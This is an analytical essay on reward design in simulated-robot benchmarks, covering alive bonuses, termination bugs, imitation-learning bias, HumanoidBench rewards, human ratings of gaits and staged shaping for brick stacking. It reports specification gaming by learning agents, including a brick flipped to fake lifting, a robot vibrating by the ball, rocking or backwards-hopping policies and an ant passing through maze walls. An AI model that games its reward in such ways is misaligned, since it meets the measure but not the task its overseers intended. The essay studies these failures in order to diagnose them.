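The second part of the condition is a setting, on by default, that ends the episode when the robot falls. When it is on, the condition is true whatever state the robot is in, so the robot gets the bonus even on the step when it becomes unhealthy. The programmer may have thought no check was necessary because an unhealthy robot gets no further steps. Walker2d-v2 has a simpler version of the same fault, as its code adds 1 to the reward with no condition.

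Version 4 kept this behaviour, although the Farama Foundation documented the bonus in Walker2d-v4 as a constant reward "if the ant is 'healthy' after timestep". (The word "ant" on a Walker2d page suggests that someone copied the text.) The code did not match its documentation, so this was a coding error.

MushroomRL's version of Ant has "and" where Gym's code has "or". This removes the bonus for the step in which the robot falls, but it introduces a new error. If a researcher turns termination off, the robot never receives the bonus, even while upright.

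| Condition for the bonus | Falling step, termination on | Upright step, termination off |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy or termination on (Hopper-v3) | Pays | Pays |
| Healthy and termination on (MushroomRL's Ant) | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Healthy (v5) | Does not pay | Pays |

Each fall adds one extra bonus to the return, worth 5 points in Humanoid and 1 point in Hopper and Walker2d. The extra bonus makes up about 5% of the return if a humanoid falls after 20 steps and 0.1% if the 5 m/s runner falls after 400. A robot that stays up for the whole episode doesn't get it, so the error barely affects the published scores of well-trained policies.

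The Farama Foundation reports that the fix results in "faster learning", but its announcement does not quantify the gain. The gain may be small, because the error added the same amount to every episode that ended in a fall and so could not change which of two falling policies had the higher return. But the error also gave a fatal action the same immediate reward as a safe one, so the learner had to infer the difference from its estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training. In v5, a fatal action in Humanoid immediately earns 5 points less than a safe one.

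### Why the sign of the reward matters

The alive bonus affects learning partly because it makes most rewards positive. Suppose a robot receives a constant reward *c* for each of *T* steps and nothing after the episode ends. Its discounted return is

$$G = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If *c* is positive, *G* grows with *T*, so the robot gains by making the episode last longer. If *c* is negative, it gains by ending the episode as soon as possible, for instance by falling on purpose. Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best when the robot controls the episode's length, but not when all episodes have the same length.

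In Ant, random torques spread evenly between −1 and 1 incur an average penalty of 1.33 per step, more than the bonus of 1. Unless it happens to move forward, an Ant that moves randomly loses about a third of a point per step. It could lose less by ending the episode early, but it does better by keeping still, which earns 1 per step. Without the bonus, keeping still would earn nothing, and an Ant that had not yet learned to control its motors would have more to gain by ending the episode quickly. The bonus thus encourages keeping still early in training, rather than ending the episode on purpose.

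Designers can also penalize a fall directly. In Gym's *Bipedal Walker*, another two-legged walking task, the robot loses 100 points for falling and earns more than 300 for reaching the far end. This penalty is the same whenever the robot falls, whereas with an alive bonus the loss depends on the time left. A humanoid standing still loses 4,950 points by falling at step 10 but only 50 by falling at step 990. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) pointed out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a humanoid that falls forward at the end can score above 5,000, because the fall counts as forward movement.

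Robotics researchers still use termination to shape behaviour, sometimes in place of reward terms. In *Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations*, Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro (2026) trained a humanoid to move about and handle objects. They turned many of the usual reward terms into constraints, and violating one during training could end the episode at random. If a violation has a 10% chance of ending an episode with 200 points of future reward left, the robot loses an average of 20 points. But if the future reward were negative, violating the constraint would increase the robot's expected total. Replacing penalties with terminations leaves fewer weights to tune, but the expected future reward must still be positive for termination to discourage violations.

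### How episode length misled imitation learning

In imitation learning, the algorithm learns from expert demonstrations instead of a reward function. Researchers often tested such methods on Hopper and similar environments, hiding the reference reward during training and using it afterwards to score the result. But episodes still ended when the robot fell, which revealed part of the task to the algorithm.

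*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied the problem in GAIL, a widely used method that trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's. The discriminator's output *D* is higher when an action looks more like the expert's, and the learner's reward rises with *D*. One common formula for that reward, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, and another, log *D*, is never positive, so researchers' choice of formula also determined whether the learner would favor long or short episodes.

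To show how much the choice could matter, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything. With the positive formula, the learner received the same reward, about 0.69, at every step. It had no demonstrations and no information about hopping, yet it scored around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score. It also did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to copy the expert's actions. Hopper's alive bonus is 1 per step, so a robot that stood still for a full episode would also score about 1,000, and the learner may have learned little more than how not to fall.

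This weakens earlier evidence for imitation methods on these tasks, because a method with positive rewards could get a respectable score on Hopper even if its discriminator had learned nothing from the expert.

On tasks where the robot should finish quickly, the positive formula does harm. Kostrikov and colleagues constructed an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator pays about 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the step to the goal, and almost nothing for going back. With γ = 0.99 the discounted returns are

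$$\text{expert: } 0.30 + 0.99(0.48) \approx 0.77$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.30 + 0 + 0.98(0.30) + 0.97(0.48) \approx 1.06$$

The detour has a higher return because it includes the reward for the first step twice. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for that step were less than about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal.

A better discriminator does not solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for exactly the expert's action and zero for anything else. Suppose a learner makes one expert move, undoes it and repeats this forever. It receives the reward on every second step. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 50 times the fixed reward, which is more than an expert gets by finishing the task in fewer than 70 steps.

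Kostrikov and colleagues found the same failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, a learner with the positive formula failed completely. Formulas that allow negative rewards have the opposite problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert and gives the learner negative rewards, so it often ends the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

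Their remedy was to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. After the final step *T*, the robot enters an imaginary "absorbing" state and stays there forever, and the discriminator learns a reward, *r*ₐ, for each step spent there. The return from the last step becomes

$$G_T = r_T + \gamma\,r_{a} + \gamma^2 r_{a} + \cdots = r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{a}$$

At γ = 0.99, the added part is 99 times the reward for the absorbing state. If that reward is about the same as for an ordinary step, the learner gains nothing by ending the episode sooner or later. With this change, the algorithm quickly learned the arm tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes the practical drawbacks of the change, which turns a task of finite length into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment.

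### The seals environments

The seals environments, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, address the problem in the benchmark instead of the algorithm. They remove early termination so that every episode has the same length. A constant reward then adds up to the same total for every policy, and a learner can no longer do well merely because its rewards happen to have the right sign.

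Some tasks end naturally, such as the video game CoinRun, where the reward comes at the end of a level. For these, seals includes a wrapper (code placed around an existing task) that starts a new round within the same episode when the old one ends. This can still leak information. PavelCz (2022), in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, pointed out that the wrapper discarded the last observation of each round, so the final action seemed to move the player straight to a new starting position. A model learning the reward could associate this jump with success. PavelCz proposed adding a step with zero reward between rounds to separate the jump from the action that earned the reward.

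A reviewer objected that zero is not neutral for every reward function. If each ordinary step has a reward of −1, rounds of 10 steps average −0.91 per step with the extra zero-reward step included, and rounds of 100 steps average −0.99. The learner would again have a reason to finish early. PavelCz suggested letting users set the value of the extra step, which would again leave the researcher to choose its sign.

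### Random search learns to stand still

Mania and colleagues encountered the alive bonus while testing a very simple learning method with linear policies, in which each motor's torque is a weighted sum of what the robot senses. The algorithm changes all the weights slightly in a random direction, runs one episode with that change and one with the opposite change, and compares the two returns. It repeats this for many directions and moves the weights toward the directions that produced higher returns.

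With the default rewards, the search found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues thought these were probably local optima, because the search had to go through policies that fell early to find one that walked, and the bonus discouraged those policies. The table above is consistent with this explanation. The method compares the returns of whole episodes, so a humanoid that runs for six seconds and falls ranks below one that never moves.

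"Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning" subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. In the three-policy example, subtracting the bonus moves the runner from last place to first and gives the standing robot a score of zero. The search then found Humanoid policies with average scores above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. With the reward weights in Humanoid-v5, a robot that stayed up for the whole episode would need an average speed of more than 5 m/s to reach that score.

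Mania and colleagues also questioned how others measured success on Humanoid. Researchers often counted the episodes an algorithm needed to reach a set score, which two earlier papers had put at 2,500 and 5,280. A robot can reach 2,500 by standing still for half an episode. At v5's weights, a robot that never falls reaches 5,280 at an average speed of only 0.22 m/s, and reaches 6,000, the score Mania and colleagues used, at 0.8 m/s.

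The comparison between random search and rival methods was not entirely even, because random search trained without the bonus for staying upright, while most of the rival results came from papers that used the standard rewards. HalfCheetah avoids this problem because it has neither a bonus nor early termination. On that task, random search needed 1,707 episodes to reach the chosen score, while TRPO, a standard algorithm at the time, needed 4,250. On Walker2d, which has a bonus, random search needed 24,000 episodes even with the bonus removed, more than the 14,250 TRPO needed.

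### The case for the bonus as a training aid

The usual defence of the alive bonus is that it helps exploration. A robot has to stay up before it can practise walking, and the bonus rewards staying up from the first second. Mania and colleagues guessed that the designers had in mind the many algorithms that explore by adding random noise to every action. This noise keeps the robot moving even when its policy would have it stand still, and can push it into its first steps. Random search instead changes the policy's weights and runs each new policy without adding noise to its actions, so a robot whose policy has it stand still gets no such push.

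The Hopper experiment with the untrained discriminator supports part of this defence, because a constant reward and a termination rule were enough to teach the robot to stay up for much longer than an untrained one. Random search succeeded without the bonus, which shows that some learners do not need it and can do worse with it. Neither result shows how much the bonus helps the noisy algorithms for which it was probably intended. Finding out would require training those algorithms with and without the bonus and scoring both versions by the same physical measure.

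The bonus has little effect on the final ranking of robots that never fall, since it adds the same 5,000 points to each of their Humanoid scores. Even if the bonus helps in training, that is no reason to count it in the benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* kept the training reward separate from the score by measuring distance in such tasks. The current version, Humanoid-v5, returns the bonus and the forward reward separately, as `reward_survive` and `reward_forward`, so researchers can train on their sum and report how far the robot moved.

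## Forward speed as a stand-in for walking and running

Scoring a robot by the distance it covers removes the alive bonus from the score, but distance is still only a proxy for the stated tasks, which are to walk, run or crawl. The rewards measure how fast the robot's body moves forward, sometimes with a few terms for posture, and a robot can move forward in many ways that few people would call walking.

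### HalfCheetah on its back

HalfCheetah is a flat figure with one front leg and one back leg. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on exploration methods, gives its reward for each step as

$$r_t = v_t - 0.1\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

where *v* is the forward velocity in metres per second. The six torques lie between −1 and 1, so the effort penalty is at most 0.6, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The return therefore gives the robot's average speed to within 0.6 m/s and says nothing about how it moved. In the results that Mania and colleagues collected for ten million steps of training, their own random search scored 5,024, which means 5.0 to 5.6 m/s. SAC, a widely used algorithm, scored about 11,500, or 11.5 to 12.1 m/s. Either robot could have been on its feet or on its back.

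Irpan (2018), a researcher at Google Brain, published a video of a HalfCheetah moving forward on its back. He guessed that the robot first learned from random actions to fall forward, because this gave more reward than standing still. In his account, it then learned to use a burst of force to turn the fall into a backflip, which gave slightly more reward. Once the robot was landing on its back every time, moving forward from there was probably easier to learn than getting up and running.

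Irpan did not count the upside-down cheetah as reward hacking, a term he kept for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. He blamed poor exploration, which had left the cheetah in a local optimum. On his account, the learner failed if running on its feet would have earned more reward, and the reward function was at fault if it would have earned less.

The other reports mostly support Irpan. In *GEP-PG*, a cheetah that ran too fast sometimes fell, and its performance dropped suddenly. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that the robot tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. The researchers used a planner, which picks actions by simulating many possible sequences, and they gave the robot's tilt more weight in the reward so that the planner could solve the task. In both cases, flipping over looks like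 a hazard of high speed rather than a way to reach it. AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021) gives some reason for doubt, because it contrasts the expected gait with what an agent did after careful tuning. Tuning should make failures of the learning algorithm rarer, so the expected gait may not be the one that earns the most reward.

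The HalfCheetah reward does not depend on posture, so a cheetah on its back receives the same reward as an upright one moving at the same speed with the same effort. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page has no rule about posture either, and describes the goal only as making the cheetah run forward as fast as possible.

Researchers who wanted the cheetah to stay upright have had to write their own rules. The 2020 planning paper stopped the motors once the robot tilted more than 90 degrees. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which studies robots that can request a reset, set the limit at 120 degrees and labelled anything beyond it irreversible. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) asked a language model for a function that returns 1 if the cheetah has flipped over. The function checks whether the angle is more than 90 degrees in either direction, but HalfCheetah's angle doesn't reset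 after a full turn. A cheetah that somersaults and lands on its feet has an angle of 360 degrees, so the function would wrongly return 1. *When to Ask for Help* avoids this error by normalising the angle first.

### Humanoids that hop, swirl and flail

Humanoid's episodes end when the torso drops too low, so the robot can't run on its back, but the height rule still allows many other gaits. Mania and colleagues trained it from 100 random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training). Some of the resulting robots hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared on the seeds where training was slower. Mania and colleagues treat them as local optima, so by Irpan's test they are failures of the learner.

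An older example is a 2017 video by Heess and colleagues, in which a simulated humanoid flails its arms as it runs. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* describes the flailing as probably a local optimum too, and reports similar behaviour in its own robot, Robosimian. The paper limits the robot's available actions and leaves the reward unchanged. This is sensible if the flailing is a failure of learning, but if it helps the robot balance at speed, a better learner would flail just as much.

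Watching a trained robot can't settle this, because its behaviour depends on both the reward and the learner. HumanoidBench publishes its reward formulas in full, so readers can examine the reward separately.

### HumanoidBench multiplies posture by speed

HumanoidBench's walking reward is more careful than HalfCheetah's. Sferrazza and colleagues give it as a product of four factors, each between 0 and 1:

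$$R_{\text{walk}} = \text{height} \times \text{upright} \times e \times \text{speed}$$

Three of the factors come directly from a function called `tol`, borrowed from the DeepMind Control Suite. It returns 1 while a quantity is inside a target range and falls towards 0 outside it, over a distance called the margin. The fourth factor, *e*, is for low effort and uses the same function inside a formula:

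$$e = 0.2\,\Big[4 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{tol}(u_i,(0,0),10)\Big]$$

Here *u* is the list of *n* motor inputs.

| Factor | Equals 1 when | How it falls |
|---|---|---|
| height | The head is at least 1.65 m up | Steeply, over a margin of 0.41 m |
| upright | The torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical | Slowly, and is still above 0.5 with the torso horizontal |
| *e* | The motors do no work | Never below 0.8 |
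| speed | The robot moves forward at 1 m/s or more | Towards 0 as the robot comes to a stop |

Multiplying the factors works better than adding them when a robot stands perfectly but doesn't move. Its speed factor is near 0, so its whole reward is near 0, whereas Humanoid's additive reward gives a motionless robot 5 points per step.

None of the factors in the product refers to the legs, the feet or the arms. The effort factor can reduce the reward by at most 20%, so a robot that holds its head high, moves at 1 m/s and drives every motor as hard as it can still earns at least 0.8 per step, or 800 over 1,000 steps. A return of 700 counts as success, so a robot can succeed while flailing.

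The speed factor doesn't match the task description either. The stated goal is to keep the forward velocity close to 1 m/s, but the target range runs from 1 m/s to infinity, so a robot sprinting at 4 m/s gets the full speed score on the walking task. The error is small and easy to verify because the description gives a specific speed.

The paper also defines "forward" inconsistently. The main text defines the velocity along a fixed direction in the simulated world, while the appendix defines it relative to the robot's own body. Under the first definition, a robot that faces backwards and hops towards the finish earns full reward. Under the second, that robot has negative velocity and earns almost nothing, but a robot walking in circles could earn full reward.

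### Crawling pays more than half its reward at a standstill

In the crawling task, the robot has to move through a tunnel at close to 1 m/s. Most of this reward is a sum:

$$R_{\text{crawl}} = \text{tunnel} \times (0.1\,e + 0.25\,\text{low} + 0.25\,\text{orientation} + 0.4\,\text{speed})$$

The tunnel factor is 1 while the robot is within a metre of the tunnel's centre line and 0 otherwise. The "low" term is meant to keep the head and torso between 0.6 and 1 metre above the ground, and the orientation term is meant to keep the body pitched forward by about 82 degrees.

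Only 0.4 of the reward depends on movement. A robot that stays still on all fours in the tunnel earns up to 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6 per step, or 600 over an episode, which is 86% of the 700 that counts as success. To reach 700, it needs an average speed factor of only 0.25. If that factor rises in a straight line from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 1 m/s, rocking backwards and forwards at 0.5 m/s is enough, because the factor is 0.5 on each forward stroke and 0 on each backward one, an average of 0.25.

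Proper crawling would still earn up to 1,000, so the reward for it is higher than for rocking. The problem comes from combining partial credit for posture with a success threshold of 700.

Another task in the benchmark, walking through a forest of thin poles, has the same weakness. Half the reward is for stable standing and half is for speed, and touching a pole cuts the total to a tenth. A robot that stands still in front of the poles earns about 500. An early attempt to get through them could easily earn less, much as Humanoid's alive bonus can make standing still score higher than a first attempt at walking.

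### Two people rate 257 clips

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, measured how far such scores depart from human judgement. For each clip, two raters read the task description and rated completion (whether the robot did the task) on a five-point scale. For most clips they also rated naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The clips appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which method had produced them.

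The study then compared each episode's completion ratings with its benchmark score. On HumanoidBench, this score was the reference reward divided by the success threshold of 700, capped at 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Tasks | Mean score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
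| Assistax | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The low correlations have different causes. On Gym MuJoCo, the score is usually a physical quantity such as distance, which is hard to judge by eye, so some disagreement is likely even if the score is right. The distant camera partly explains the low correlation on Assistax, where the raters were more generous than the benchmark. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher, giving an average of 0.10 to robots that the reference reward scored at 0.33.

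If the raters give nearly every HumanoidBench clip the lowest mark, their marks barely distinguish the clips, and the correlation with the reward will be low however good the reward is. The difference between the two averages is clearer evidence than the correlation that the reward did not match the raters' judgments.

Of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters reported high confidence in all 73. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward (a return of about 525), and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In the published examples, the robots flail on both the walking and crawling tasks.

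These policies were trained on rewards written by a language model, not on the reference reward. Most of the methods in the study used the reference reward only to choose among the results. The nine policies therefore show that flailing can score well on the reference reward, but not that a robot trained directly on it would flail.

### Policies that nobody trained

The study's two scripted policies, the backwards hopper and the one that rocks in place, both earned at least 75% of the reference reward, comparable to the nine trained policies. No learning produced the scripted policies, so their rewards answer the objection that the trained policies reflect reinforcement learning's tendency to find strange solutions more than they reflect the reward.

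The upside-down HalfCheetah didn't have this control, and that is why Irpan and others could reasonably blame the learner.

The formulas explain how both scripts could score so well. The walking reward has no term for the direction the robot faces, which is consistent with the hopper's score. (The crawling reward does, because it compares the robot's orientation with a single fixed one.) If the hopper earned its reward on the walking task, the code must measure velocity along a fixed direction in the world, as the main text of the HumanoidBench paper says, and the appendix is wrong.

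Rocking in place is much easier to explain on the crawling task, where a robot earns a reward of 600 for posture alone. On the walking task, a robot that ended where it began would need an uneven rhythm, such as moving forward at 1 m/s for 60% of the time and back at 1.5 m/s for the other 40%, with its head up throughout. This motion would earn about 0.6 per step. It is possible in theory but hard to do.

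The two scripts also differ in how serious a fault they reveal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says that robots can maximise these rewards without walking or crawling as a human would. This is plausible for the hopper, which could in principle earn the full reward, but too strong for the rocker, which loses part of the speed term on every backward stroke. To compare methods, the study scored HumanoidBench by average forward speed instead of the reference reward. Average speed catches the rocker, which averages about zero, but not the hopper.

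The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. On clips that both saw, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, the latter from 17 clips. The study included only two of HumanoidBench's 27 tasks. Every clip showed a policy from one of the methods being compared, so the raters had no well-made walking gait on the same robot as a reference. Some of the low marks could therefore reflect how the robot looks whenever it moves.

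The raters may also have found it hard to separate their two questions. Across all benchmarks, naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with completion ratings but only 0.47 with the benchmark score. Someone who thinks a robot isn't really walking will probably say that it hasn't completed a walking task. But of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

### Forty-six people compare two humanoids

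*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) supports the same finding with a larger comparison and more independent raters. It tested two controllers for a simulated humanoid with 56 joints, on tasks such as running along a corridor, jumping hurdles and climbing stairs. In the tasks where the robot used a camera, the reward was proportional to forward velocity. One controller, trained with the TD-MPC2 algorithm, learned from the task reward alone. The other, Puppeteer, first learned to imitate 836 recordings of human movement and then to steer those movements towards the task.

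Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 earned similar returns on every task except the stairs. The researchers then showed 46 students pairs of roughly ten-second clips and asked which looked more natural. The students preferred Puppeteer in 96% of responses, called the two equal in 4%, and never preferred TD-MPC2.

TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer earned similar rewards, although the students found the difference between them obvious. On the stairs, the students preferred Puppeteer, but TD-MPC2 earned more reward because it moved faster. It had learned to "roll" up the steps, while Puppeteer walked. To prevent such behaviour, the benchmark ended the episode if anything but a foot touched the floor. The researchers had found that TD-MPC2's behaviour became highly unrealistic without this rule, but on the stairs the rule was evidently not enough.

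This study addressed a narrower question than the 2026 study. The students judged which of two robots looked more natural, not whether either had done its task, and the developers of one of the two methods ran the comparison. The students agreed with each other much more than the two raters did, possibly because choosing between two clips is easier than scoring one clip out of five.

The difference may also have been more than cosmetic. On the hurdles, Puppeteer's torso averaged 96 centimetres above the ground, compared with 86 for TD-MPC2. Puppeteer also stayed up longer, with episodes averaging 101 steps over the course of training, compared with 71 for TD-MPC2.

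### An ant that walked through walls

Rewards based on position, like those based on speed, don't measure how the robot moves. The sparse version of AntMaze's reward depends only on whether the ant is close enough to the goal. The route isn't scored because the walls are supposed to block any route that isn't a solution.

abagaria, in *[Bug Report] Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, reported that the ant could sometimes pass through the maze walls. The user was training the ant with an algorithm that adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. A plot of the ant's positions showed one path that went through a wall near the start and came out near the goal. This happened rarely at first, but more and more reliably as training went on.

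The bonus explains the increase. The far side of a wall is unfamiliar to an ant that hasn't yet found the way around, so accidentally passing through the wall earns a large bonus, and the algorithm learns to repeat it. An algorithm without the bonus might have passed through the wall once in thousands of episodes without anyone noticing.

The underlying fault is in the physics, as with Pusher's weightless object, rather than in the reward function. It matters because an ant that reaches the goal through the wall gets the same reward as one that solves the maze. The report comes from a single user of version 5 of the task and was still open in June 2025, so it is unknown how often other people's ants have gone through the wall.

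### Is an ugly gait an error?

Few people would accept an ant that walks through walls as a valid solution. It is harder to decide whether to accept a humanoid that flails forward at the required speed, because the documentation often doesn't specify how the robot should move.

The simplest argument for not counting an ugly gait as an error is that the robot did what the task description says. If the goal is to run forward as fast as possible, the fastest gait is the right answer, whatever it looks like. The descriptions are also too vague to require a natural gait. The Farama Foundation's overview page gives Humanoid's goal as running, but the task's own page gives it as walking. HalfCheetah doesn't even have a clear natural gait, because no real animal has one front leg and one back leg. The overview calls it a quadruped, while *GEP-PG* calls it bipedal.

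Speed is also a practical measure for researchers, who use these benchmarks to compare algorithms, because nobody has to judge it. Two raters in the same study agreed only moderately about naturalness. A style term in the reward would need more hand-set weights, and every new term is another chance to make a mistake.

Designers plainly meant "walk" and "crawl" in their ordinary senses. HumanoidBench's reward includes terms for head height and an upright torso, which would be unnecessary if only speed mattered. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* documentation describes a similar reward, which multiplies head height, torso angle and pelvis height. Irpan wrote that a cheetah on its back "definitely isn't what I wanted", and several research groups have since added rules to prevent it. Because users keep making the same repair, the original task description probably left something out.

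Gait also has consequences for real machines. Menlo, which develops a humanoid called Asimov, penalises large contact forces in training, both to discourage stomping and to protect the robot from impacts. It also sets separate limits on how far each leg joint may stray from its normal pose, with the tightest at the ankles because the real ankles have little range. A policy that flails or stomps could score well in simulation and damage the hardware. (On Assistax, a policy with a good score pressed hard enough on a patient's arm to cause severe pain.)

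A reward function can specify a gait, though this takes more work than measuring speed. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020) describes a reward framework that can train a two-legged robot to walk, run, hop, gallop or skip on request. A single policy trained on a range of gaits often stuttered when it should have hopped with its feet together, and standing still required extra penalties.

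Whether rewarding forward speed is an error depends on what people conclude from the score. If a paper reports that its algorithm made HalfCheetah move at 12 m/s, the robot's posture is irrelevant and the reward has no error. But the return doesn't support a claim that the robot learned to run, and a reader would need to see the video to check it.

The first reading fits HumanoidBench less well, because Sferrazza and colleagues present the locomotion tasks partly as basic skills that a robot can later use for handling objects. A robot that hops backwards would be facing away from the shelf when it arrived, and one that flails its arms couldn't carry a package. For this purpose, rewarding backwards hopping is a design error, even though the hopping satisfies the one-sentence description. Rewarding the rocking robot is an error on any reading because it doesn't go anywhere.

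Judging a gait by what the robot can do next also avoids the problem of taste. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) has nine tasks in which a simulated humanoid must walk to an object and handle it, each with a yes-or-no success test. The gait counts only through its results, but the test can still be demanding, because a robot that stops slightly out of place may be unable to reach the object. A robot that flailed on its way to the table would still pass if it then picked up the object.

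## Rewards and success tests for arms and hands

A robot arm's task usually has a definite result, such as one brick resting on top of another, and code can check that result more directly than it can check a gait. But an untrained arm almost never produces the result by chance, so designers typically reward each stage of the task: reaching for the object, grasping it, lifting it and placing it.

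### A staged reward for stacking bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At every step the robot received the reward for the furthest stage it had reached.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
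|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is stacked on the second | 1 |

The most complete version of the reward added two smooth terms. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the second brick.

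With the stacking reward alone, the arm never learned the task. When the researchers added the grasping reward, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a reward for reaching as well, it learned to grasp much faster but still did not stack. It learned the whole task only with the version that included the smooth terms.

A robot that held its brick just above the second one for the entire episode would earn at most 0.5 × 150 = 75, below the mean return of 100 that Popov and colleagues used as the threshold for reliable stacking. To exceed 100, a robot must keep the bricks stacked for more than 50 steps. The margin is much smaller in HumanoidBench's crawling task, where posture alone earns most of the points needed for success.

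### How the stacking reward failed along the way

Popov and colleagues reported three failures from when they were designing this reward. In one, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

Stacking still earns more reward in the long run, so holding the brick was probably a local optimum. Suppose 100 steps are left, and an attempt to stack takes 10 steps, during which the robot earns nothing. Suppose also that a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards. Holding the brick earns 0.25 × 100 = 25. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns 90*p* on average, which is more than 25 only if *p* is above about 28%. An arm that has just learned to grasp will succeed far less often than that.

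In another failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. The grasping reward depends only on the brick's height, so any grip that raises the brick earns the full reward, including one that leaves a finger where the second brick has to go.

In the best-known failure, the arm flipped a brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the thickness of the brick without any lifting.

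The two accounts suggest different kinds of error. A wrong reference point sounds like a coding error, with the right formula applied to the wrong part of the brick. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as a design error. They say a fuller description of a stacked brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, and that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

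They also partly defend such behaviour, arguing that when comparing learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the winner used a loophole, because finding one shows that the algorithm is good at maximising reward. But a high return doesn't show that the robot learned the task the benchmark is named after, as with HalfCheetah's speed.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A robot can also collect one stage's reward indefinitely. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that received extra reward for getting the ball. It stayed next to the ball and vibrated, touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score. According to the slides, balancing the rewards for getting the ball and for scoring could help but is hard in practice.

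Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this problem without any balancing. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), they proved that a designer can add a term of the following form to any reward without changing which policy is best:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state *s*, such as how close the object is to its goal, and γ is the discount factor. The robot gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over *T* steps, the discounted total is

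$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode goes on forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. It depends on the starting state, which the robot doesn't choose, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

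A plain bonus for being close to the goal lacks this guarantee. Suppose a gripper holds an object 0.1 metres from its goal. Placing the object ends the episode and pays 10, and γ is 0.99. The designer is considering three kinds of shaping:

- a distance bonus, which pays 1 − *d* at every step, where *d* is the distance to the goal in metres
- a progress bonus, which pays 1 point for each metre the object moves towards the goal and nothing when it moves away
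- potential-based shaping with Φ = 1 − *d*, and a potential of zero once the episode has ended

The table gives the discounted return of three policies, one of which moves the object back and forth between 0.1 and 0.5 metres from the goal.

| Policy | No shaping | Distance bonus | Progress bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the object at once | 10 | 11 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
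| Holds it still forever | 0 | 90 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Moves it back and forth forever | 0 | 69.9 | 19.9 | −0.9 |

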